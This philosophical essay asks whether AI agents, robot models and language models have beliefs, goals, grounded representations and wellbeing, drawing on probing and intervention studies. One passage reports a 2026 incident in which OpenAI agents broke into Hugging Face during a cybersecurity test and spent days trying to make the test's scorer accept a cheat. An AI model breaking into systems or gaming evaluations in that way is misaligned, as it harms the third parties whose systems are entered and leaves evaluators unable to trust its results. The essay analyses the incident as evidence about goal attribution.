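The researchers looked for a map in the agent's final memory by training a decoder to draw the floor plan around the agent's route from that memory. The drawing's overlap with the true plan was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network that had followed the same route. Some of this accuracy came from what the decoder had learned about houses in general. For example, if the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often correctly drew another parallel to it, as in a corridor.

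The researchers also copied the agent's final memory into a second agent, which then made the same journey from the beginning. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85.0% for efficiency, 22 points higher than the first. A version of the second agent that started with an empty memory scored 13 points lower than the one with the copied memory, so the memory accounts for a little over half of the improvement. The copied memory helped equally on the return journey, as one would expect of a map.

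However, the researchers had trained the second agent to use memories like these. Similarly, someone who finds a hiker's diary might work out a shortcut from it that the hiker never noticed. The transplant shows more than decoding does, because it shows that the memory can guide a new route. It doesn't show that the first agent used the memory that way.

Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that they could decode maps from agents with a depth camera. They suggest that these agents had easier ways to solve the task. A different decoder might have found a map, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every good navigator has one.

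### Plans in a puzzle-playing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no separate model for predicting the effects of its moves.

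The agent's network has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. One probe used these numbers to predict whether the agent would later step onto a square and from which direction, and another to predict whether the agent would push a box off the square and which way. Both did far better than probes that used only the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions improved during the wait, as if the agent were refining a plan.

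They then tried to change the plan. They built levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and others in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without interference, it chose the short one. If *g* is the list of 32 numbers for a square and *w* is the direction that a probe associates with a certain prediction, the intervention is:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*

They added the direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a direction pointing along the long route at its start. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of a similar size.

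| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions worked better in every layer, although the random results varied widely and the difference for boxes in the first layer was modest. After some interventions, the probes also showed a new connected route across squares that the researchers hadn't changed, as we would expect if the agent had formed a different plan. This is some evidence against the objection that "never" simply makes the agent avoid a square and has nothing to do with planning.

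Bush and colleagues have good evidence of a vehicle, a correlation and a use. On a theory like Shea's, training by reward could also supply a standard of error. However, these states seem closer to intentions than to beliefs, because when the researchers made the network predict that the agent would take the long route, the agent took it and made the prediction true. A clearer test of belief would change a state that concerns something the agent doesn't control, such as the position of a wall, and check whether the agent tries to walk around a wall that isn't there.

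### Robot models that take instructions

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

Several studies decode facts from OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) sets out to decode relations such as one object being inside another, using two probes for each of 33 layers. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) found that probes could predict how the robot's situation would change from one step to the next, and did so better from the model's internal activity than from a baseline. They conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, but decoding this information doesn't show whether the model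 uses it to choose its movements.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in OpenVLA that favoured words such as "fast", "slow" or "up", then intervened by holding groups of them at a fixed level of activity while the model controlled a simulated arm. On average, the arm moved about 28% further with the "fast" neurons held fixed than with the "slow" ones, though the effect ranged from almost nothing to large. OpenVLA's robot training only taught it to imitate movements, yet neurons associated with a word could affect movement in the appropriate way. These neurons may work more like commands than like descriptions of how fast the arm is moving.

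Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, show how far decoding and use can come apart. In each of five robot models, a probe could tell which category of instruction the model had received (such as a correct one or an empty one) with over 99% accuracy. They also measured how often the models succeeded without any instruction. These are the results for three of them on tasks where the scene itself gave strong clues about what to do:

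| Model | Success with the correct instruction | Success with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 31.6% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0% |

The probes did equally well on all three models, but SmolVLA couldn't do the tasks without an instruction and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed one. On tasks where the scene gave fewer clues, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 98% to 12% without an instruction, so whether a model uses this information also depends on the situation. A model can also use an instruction without understanding it. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

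Grant and colleagues also copied internal activity from one trial into another. On the tasks with fewer clues, π0.5 succeeded 90% of the time with the correct instruction and 6% with an empty one. When they gave it an empty instruction but copied in activity from a correctly instructed trial, success rose to 80%. In four of the five models, they could restore the choice of goal by changing only the activity at the positions where the instruction would have been. Random changes of matching size and changes taken from the wrong task didn't have this effect. This is good evidence that the activity helps select a goal.

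In an experiment with a real robot arm, the researchers recorded π0.5's activity while the arm picked up an object. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm and copied the recorded activity into a new trial. In all 50 trials, the arm reached for the place where the object had been. It sometimes picked up another block there, and otherwise closed its gripper on nothing.

Grant and colleagues copied activity recorded with the object in its old position into what appear to be the last two of the 18 layers that generate movement. With this activity copied in throughout the trial, the arm reached for the old position, which seems to resemble Sally looking for her marble in the basket after Anne has moved it. Without it, the arm went to the object's new position. Copying activity into such late layers is close to replaying the original movement commands, which would send the arm to the old position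 whether or not anything in the model represented the object as being there. The experiment therefore adds less support than it seems to for Grant and colleagues' claim that the model's movements are tied to fixed coordinates, although other studies, in which robot models fail when objects move slightly, also support that claim.

A better test for a belief-like state would change only the activity that carries the object's location, before the model has worked out a movement. The researchers could then start the arm from several positions. If the arm took a suitable path to the same wrong place each time, the replay of a single movement could no longer explain the error.

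## Beliefs and goals in language models and the agents built on them

When a robot arm reaches for the wrong place, we know whose behaviour we are explaining, because the arm is a single object with a camera and a gripper. It is less clear what people mean when they ask what a chatbot believes. They may be asking about the trained language model, the one conversation they are having, or a larger program that uses the model to carry out a task.

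A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Many layers of calculation change these vectors, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. To write a reply, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its calculations. In pre-training, they adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a very large collection of text. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights again so that the model's replies meet other standards, such as being helpful and accurate.

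### Which system has the beliefs

Suppose a country moves its capital a month after a language model finishes training, and the model names the old city when a user asks for the capital. The move couldn't have affected the weights, so we can explain the answer as McGregor and Chrisley's scientist explained the blob, by saying that the model answers as it would if the capital hadn't moved. Now suppose the user mentions the move at the start of the conversation. The weights are still the same, but the conversation now includes the news. If the model still names the old city, and we treat the conversation as the system, we can't explain the mistake by saying that the move couldn't have affected the system.

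Where we draw the system's boundary matters again when a program has a memory. Suppose an assistant saves a note that its user's flight leaves at noon, and somebody secretly changes the note to 3 p.m. If the system is only the model, the note is part of its surroundings, and the model reads it correctly. But the change tampers with the system's own memory if the system is the whole program, which now has a false belief about the flight.

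| What we treat as the system | What is inside it | What reaches it from outside | Its typical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | Numbers that stay fixed after training | The training text and ratings, then nothing | The world as the training text describes it |
| One conversation | The weights, the text so far and the activity it produces | The user's messages | Exchanges like those in fine-tuning |
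| An agent with memory, tools and a task | One or more models, saved files and the program that runs them | Instructions, search results and other output from its tools | The websites, files or simulated places where it works |

Several machines may share the work of one conversation, so none of these boundaries is a surface in space. But an observer can still list the channels through which information enters, which is what McGregor and Chrisley's argument requires of a boundary. Choosing a typical environment is harder. If nearly all the tasks in an agent's training were simulations, an observer who relies on the typical environment may say that the agent mistakes a real company's website for a simulated one.

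Goals also depend on which system we consider. If a buyer and a seller each use an assistant built on the same model, one assistant tries to lower the price and the other tries to raise it. Each assistant has a goal about the price, but the weights they share do not.

In a 2026 blog post about their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same issue for content. In a system that combines models with memory and tools, the thing that represents could be the model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole program, or a process that runs over time. They suggest that different parts may get their content in different ways.

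### Explaining what an agent does

Attributing beliefs and goals is easiest to defend for an agent with a memory. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and a program records what it observes as sentences in a file. A language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

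Someone who knows about the party can make sense of a long series of conversations that otherwise have little in common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that interpretationists should accept that such agents have beliefs and desires. They think most dispositionalists, who define beliefs and desires by what a system is disposed to do, should accept it too. Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire is close to the belief-goal rule. He holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

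Interpretationists disagree about whether a system has beliefs whenever we can suitably interpret it as having them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, on which such an interpretation is enough, and supplemented interpretationism, on which some further conditions must also hold. Pure interpretationism may imply that thermometers have beliefs, and it has trouble with the trivial interpretations that fit every system. Dennett avoids this by requiring that beliefs and desires explain the system better than its physics or design would.

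Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest another condition to exclude puppets. A skilled puppeteer could make a marionette behave just like someone with beliefs and desires, but the marionette makes each movement because the puppeteer had that movement in mind. They propose that a system has beliefs and desires only if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning anyone else's thoughts about that behaviour. They think this also excludes companies. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and we explain the filing by what the lawyer believes about Microsoft's actions.

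The party planner meets this condition, since nobody decided that it should invite a particular resident on a particular morning. An assistant that sends an email exactly as its user dictated it fails the condition, at least for that action. But a soldier who fires on command also fails it for that action, because an officer had the shot in mind, and the soldier certainly has beliefs and desires. The condition therefore works better as a test of a system's behaviour as a whole. Applied that way, it distinguishes the soldier, who does many things each day that no officer has thought about, from a marionette, whose puppeteer has thought about nearly everything it does.

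List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also starts from Dennett, but worries that his account makes agency depend largely on the observer. List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as an agent. This makes the answer depend less on any one observer's convenience, though we still have to decide which explanations are good.

Investigators often have to decide which of several possible goals explains an agent's behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI reported that the agents did this to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*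 (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked.

The two goals predict different behaviour once the agents have a way to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says the agents found one within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Agents that only wanted solutions would have had little reason to do this. Stronger evidence would come from giving agents like these the solutions and seeing whether they still investigated the scorer. METR's report also describes one agent that refused to take part, so not every agent in the test had this motive.

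The evidence is weaker for a language model on its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that its desires are stable enough for it to count as an agent. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have robust dispositions to act.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

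Some researchers think a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply, as they did in earlier work, that this argument confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system achieves it. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and people came to keep track of many truths because doing so helped. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein say we have to look inside the model to find out whether it does.

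Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts. Suppose somebody says that a statement has probability *x*, and we pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If she thinks the probability is 70%, she can expect 79 cents for saying so, but only 70 cents for saying 100%. She expects to earn the most by being honest. This doesn't work for a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it.

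Herrmann and Levinstein also wrote in 2024 that language models didn't plan far ahead and had few ways to affect the world. Agents built on these models no longer have those limits, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows, so observers now have much more behaviour to interpret. But different combinations of beliefs and goals can still explain the same behaviour, which is another reason to examine the models' internal workings.

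They propose looking for an inner representation of truth, some way in which the model marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and then uses that mark to work out what to write. Researchers can search for such a mark by using a probe to try to read it from the model's activity. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief, and a representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

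**Accuracy.** The readings should mostly be correct on subjects where we expect the model to know the facts, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance, even though some of the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

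More varied sentences would help, but researchers can test a probe's accuracy only on settled facts. True statements about these facts also tend to be easy to check online and to match what most people in the West believe. A probe that detected either of these properties instead of truth would pass the test, but it would mislead us about open questions, where we most want to know what a model believes.

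**Coherence** requires that if a model marks a sentence as true, it marks the negation as false, and that it gives similar marks to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd. Burns and colleagues used a form of coherence to train probes in 2022, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes also failed on sentences rephrased with negations. Coherence alone is too weak a standard, because many properties besides truth are coherent. For example, the sentences that would have been true if Napoleon had won at Waterloo are as consistent with each other as the sentences that are true.

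**Uniformity** means that the same probe should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and plants. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found cases in which the direction in a model's activity that separated true from false statements seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity.

The model should **use** the representation as one would use a belief. Suppose a user who is going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers change the model's activity so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model might recommend the newspaper. In a simpler test, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and changed the activity that seemed to encode the answer. If such changes systematically make the answers worse,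 that is evidence that the model uses that activity. For most other tasks, we don't know what effect to expect from such changes, because we don't know what the model is aiming at. True beliefs would help it deceive its user as much as inform her.

Of the four standards, coherence and use bear more on whether a model has beliefs at all than uniformity and accuracy do. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since a representation that took a different form for every subject would be hard for us to read. If somebody's brain stored her beliefs about cities and about numbers in different ways, we wouldn't conclude that she had no beliefs. Accuracy is also partly a practical requirement. A model trained on carefully chosen falsehoods might have many false beliefs and give us no accurate readings to start from.

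The 2025 and 2026 experiments on robot models show how a state can meet one standard and fail another. Molinari and colleagues' probes of OpenVLA test accuracy but not use. Grant and colleagues could decode the kind of instruction even from a model that hardly needed instructions. In another model, they found good evidence of use by copying activity between trials. But that activity helped to set the robot's goal, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for something that marks claims about the world as true.

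Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the best candidate for a Smallville agent's belief is a sentence in its memory file. The sentence can be true or false, and it affects what the agent does. They conclude that such agents have a language of thought, as Fodor proposed for people, and that the language is English. But a sentence in a diary can also be true or false, and it gets its meaning from the people who write and read it. A sentence in the memory file is part of the agent's own psychology only if something in the agent takes it to be about what it describes, and that depends on whether the model's inner states are about anything.

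### Whether training gives inner states a function

Harnad raised this problem for earlier AI systems in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese could not learn it from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, because each definition would lead only to more Chinese words. Bender and Koller made a similar point about language models in 2020. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and starts sending its own replies. It has never seen a coconut, so it is hard to believe that its replies are about coconuts, even if they make sense to the islanders.

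Coelho Mollo and Millière call the language-model version of this problem the vector grounding problem. They note that researchers also use "grounding" for links between words and sensory images, words and other words, speakers who agree on what they mean, and words and a database. These links all connect one representation to another, so none of them explains how any representation comes to be about the world. They think an inner state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has a history of selection or learning that gives it the function of carrying that information.

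Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet the first condition through text. People write about the things they see and use, so their words carry information about those things. For example, models trained only on text can learn vectors for colour words whose arrangement resembles that of the colours themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such a resemblance isn't enough alone, since resemblances are easy to find. Some object that the link between a model and the things described in its text is too indirect. They reply that most people can think about enriched uranium, though they have never been near it and know about it only from what others have said or written.

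The second condition is harder to meet. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and a prediction succeeds if it matches what somebody wrote, whether or not that is true. Suppose most people who write about a certain mountain give the wrong height. A model that repeats the wrong height will predict their sentences better than one that gives the correct height. An inner state that helps the model predict those sentences has the function of tracking what people write.

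Fine-tuning can change what counts as success for a language model. In the method that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, the model writes several answers to each question, and people rank them by standards that include truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that would rank highly. If an inner state survives this process because it helps the model give true answers, it gains the function of tracking the facts. A later false answer is then a failure by a standard that comes from the model's own training.

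However, the people who rank the answers reward what they believe to be true. If they all have the wrong height for the mountain, fine-tuning will favour the wrong height. On Shea's theory, a state represents whatever it correlates with, if that correlation explains the system's success without further assumptions. A correlation with the raters' opinions explains the rewards without further assumptions, while a correlation with the facts explains them only if we also assume that the raters are usually right. The theory therefore seems to imply that the state represents what the raters think.

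This problem doesn't arise when the facts, rather than a rater's opinion, determine the reward, as when training rewards a model only if the program it writes runs correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that pre-training may be enough in some restricted cases. Researchers have found that models trained to predict moves in a board game develop inner states that track the positions of the pieces and affect the next prediction. A model can hardly predict legal moves without tracking the board, so this task may itself select for states that track something other than text.

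Training gives functions to a model's weights and to the general ways they process text, but the belief that a user's flight leaves at noon exists only in one conversation. Functional theories can account for such beliefs, as Millikan's does for a bee's dance at a new angle. On these theories, a new sentence can put the model into a state with content if the model processes such sentences by a general method that training favoured.

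In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a model can acquire temporary functions from its instructions. If the prompt gives examples that match colour words to numerical codes, the model can give codes for new words, and the correct codes depend on the colours. Such temporary functions are harder to accept on a theory like Shea's. The examples specify what would count as success, but they don't preserve any of the model's states for having succeeded.

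### Representing the world without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to argue that whether a model can represent the world doesn't depend on having a body, though many people suspect it does. In the experiment, implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and feel, and every movement they make, from birth. Scientists then train a model to predict how each record continues. Its inner states would link the word "football" to the sight of a ball and the movement of kicking one. But the model would still have only recordings that people had produced by interacting with the world, just as a language model has only their text. It would know far more than a language model about the world's structure, but the difference would be one of degree.

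Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation. If engineers attach a language model to a robot just to translate spoken orders into commands, the robot's movements don't give the model's states new content. In their 2026 post, they contrast this case with models trained on images, movements and instructions together. Some of these models' inner states persist through training because they help the robot act successfully, so their function concerns the robot's surroundings. On this view, a body matters when it contributes to the history that gives the states their functions.

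Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that this misses what grounding is. He thinks organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them, and that simple organisms can do this without representing anything. He says a language model has only inherited its connection to the world from people, whereas theories based on natural functions describe creatures in close contact with their surroundings. He concludes that no test that uses only language could distinguish real grounding from exceptional mastery of language.

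He seems to be right about such tests, because we would expect good answers about coconuts in either case. But Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to how the model got its inner states and to what happens when researchers change them. The harder issue is whether a connection to the world inherited from other people is good enough. Someone who has only read about uranium has handled other metals, and can build on what she knows of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in 2026 that a language model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case. They don't think this dependence prevents the model from representing, and on a purely functional theory it need not. Cojocariu considers it decisive, because on his view the model has never encountered anything.

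Another critic asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether the models understand language. Grounding would still make some of a model's false answers its own errors and not just text that misleads a reader. But a reader of the 2026 post objects that engineers also tune the inner states of simple industrial controllers until those states guide behaviour successfully. If such tuning is enough for content, a language model may represent the world only in the way a thermostat represents the temperature, and we would still have to show that the model has beliefs.

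Even if a model's states have content, that content may not match our concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training so unlike a human life could lead a model to track features of the world for which we have no words. A probe that researchers label "truth" might then detect something that only partly overlaps with truth.

### Unity of purpose

A system can have inner states with content without being much of an agent. In *Representation and Agency*, a 2026 summary of *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), Shea argues that agency also requires some coherence among a system's goals. His example is a buffet guest who wants to eat but also wants his friends to think well of him. If the guest holds back one moment to impress them and gorges himself the next, he undoes what he has just achieved. To get much of what he wants, he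 has to weigh the two goals against each other in a fairly stable way.

When an observer attributes goals from behaviour, the goals automatically have this coherence, because behaviour that kept undoing itself would give her no pattern to explain. Realists can't rely on this, because on their view each inner state can get its content separately, from its own correlations and function. A system could therefore represent two goals accurately and keep sacrificing each to the other. Shea thinks realists should therefore add coherence as a further requirement on agency. He treats it as a matter of degree and notes that people are often quite incoherent. He also thinks a system needs it more as it gets better at pursuing each of its goals, because it then has more ways to undermine itself.

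Agents built on language models are a good test of explaining behaviour by goals, because their goals change with their instructions. Suppose an assistant manages an office budget. On Monday the manager tells it to cut costs, and it cancels the coffee delivery. On Tuesday she tells it to keep the staff happy, and it pays a fee to restart the delivery. An observer can explain both actions by saying that the assistant's goal is to carry out its latest instruction, whereas neither saving money nor pleasing the staff would explain both. This explanation is useful because the observer can read Wednesday's instruction and predict what the assistant will do.

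On the behavioural account, the assistant therefore has unity, but only because we attribute a very general goal to it. For a realist, it is still an open question whether the assistant has any unity of its own. The fact that its goals change on request doesn't settle this, since a taxi driver goes wherever each passenger asks but still wants to earn money and avoid accidents. We have to find out whether the assistant also has goals that stay the same across requests.

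We can test whether an assistant has a stable way of weighing its goals by giving it goals that conflict within a single task. Suppose its instructions are to book flights that are cheap but also arrive early. If it pays £50 to arrive an hour earlier one day and refuses to pay £10 for the same hour the next, although nothing else has changed, it has no stable way of weighing money against time. If its choices are consistent over many bookings, something in the assistant probably determines how it weighs the two, perhaps a rule in its memory or a tendency that training built into the model's weights.

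The result may also depend on what we treat as the system. The model that works for both the buyer and the seller has no single goal for the price, but it might refuse to lie for either of them. This would be a stable aim that training gave the weights, though a much narrower one than people usually mean by what a model wants.

### From goals to wellbeing

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some of these agents may matter morally because they may have wellbeing. They define wellbeing as what is good for someone in itself, not just as a means to something else. On one popular theory, a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's desires. If the Smallville agent really wants to hold a party, a successful party is good for it. On another theory, things such as knowledge and achievement are good for whoever has them, and an agent with beliefs might have these too. Goldstein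 and Kirk-Giannini think it likely enough that some AI systems have wellbeing to call for great caution, though they don't claim to have proved it.

Many people will object that nothing can be good or bad for a system without conscious experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply first that language agents might be conscious. On one theory, a mental state is conscious when it is available to many parts of a system at once, and the shared memory file of the Smallville agents may already make states available in roughly this way.

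They also deny that wellbeing requires consciousness. A person's life can improve while she is fast asleep if something she wants happens during the night. They then imagine a being that acts just like a human but experiences nothing. On the view they reject, satisfying its desires does it no good. Giving it a single unchanging experience of a plain white field would make it conscious, but it is hard to see how this could make satisfying its desires good for it.

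The white field case does show that not just any experience is enough for wellbeing. But someone who thinks wellbeing requires consciousness can agree and add that the experience has to be connected to the desires, for example by making their frustration unpleasant. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it is ad hoc to introduce a special kind of desire for this purpose. It may be less ad hoc than they suggest, because defenders of the desire theory already distinguish between kinds of desire for other reasons. Chris Heathwood holds that satisfying a desire is good for someone only if she is genuinely attracted to what she wants. On his view, a man with a strange compulsion to switch on every radio he sees gains nothing by switching one on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might count as attracted to something it pursues by reasoning from its basic goals. Their critics can reply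 that attraction has to involve feeling.

Both sides are discussing desires that a system really has, which require much more than an as-if goal. A rock that rolls towards the spot where a fence post used to be behaves as if it wanted to hit the post, but nobody thinks that removing the post was bad for the rock. Only a pure interpretationist could infer a desire directly from a successful interpretation, and she would then have to explain why the rock is different. As-if goals also aren't evidence for or against consciousness, since we can use them to predict what a system will do whether or not it feels anything. Investigators can therefore conclude that OpenAI's agents acted as if they wanted to understand the scorer, and plan the next test accordingly, without deciding whether stopping the agents was bad for them.
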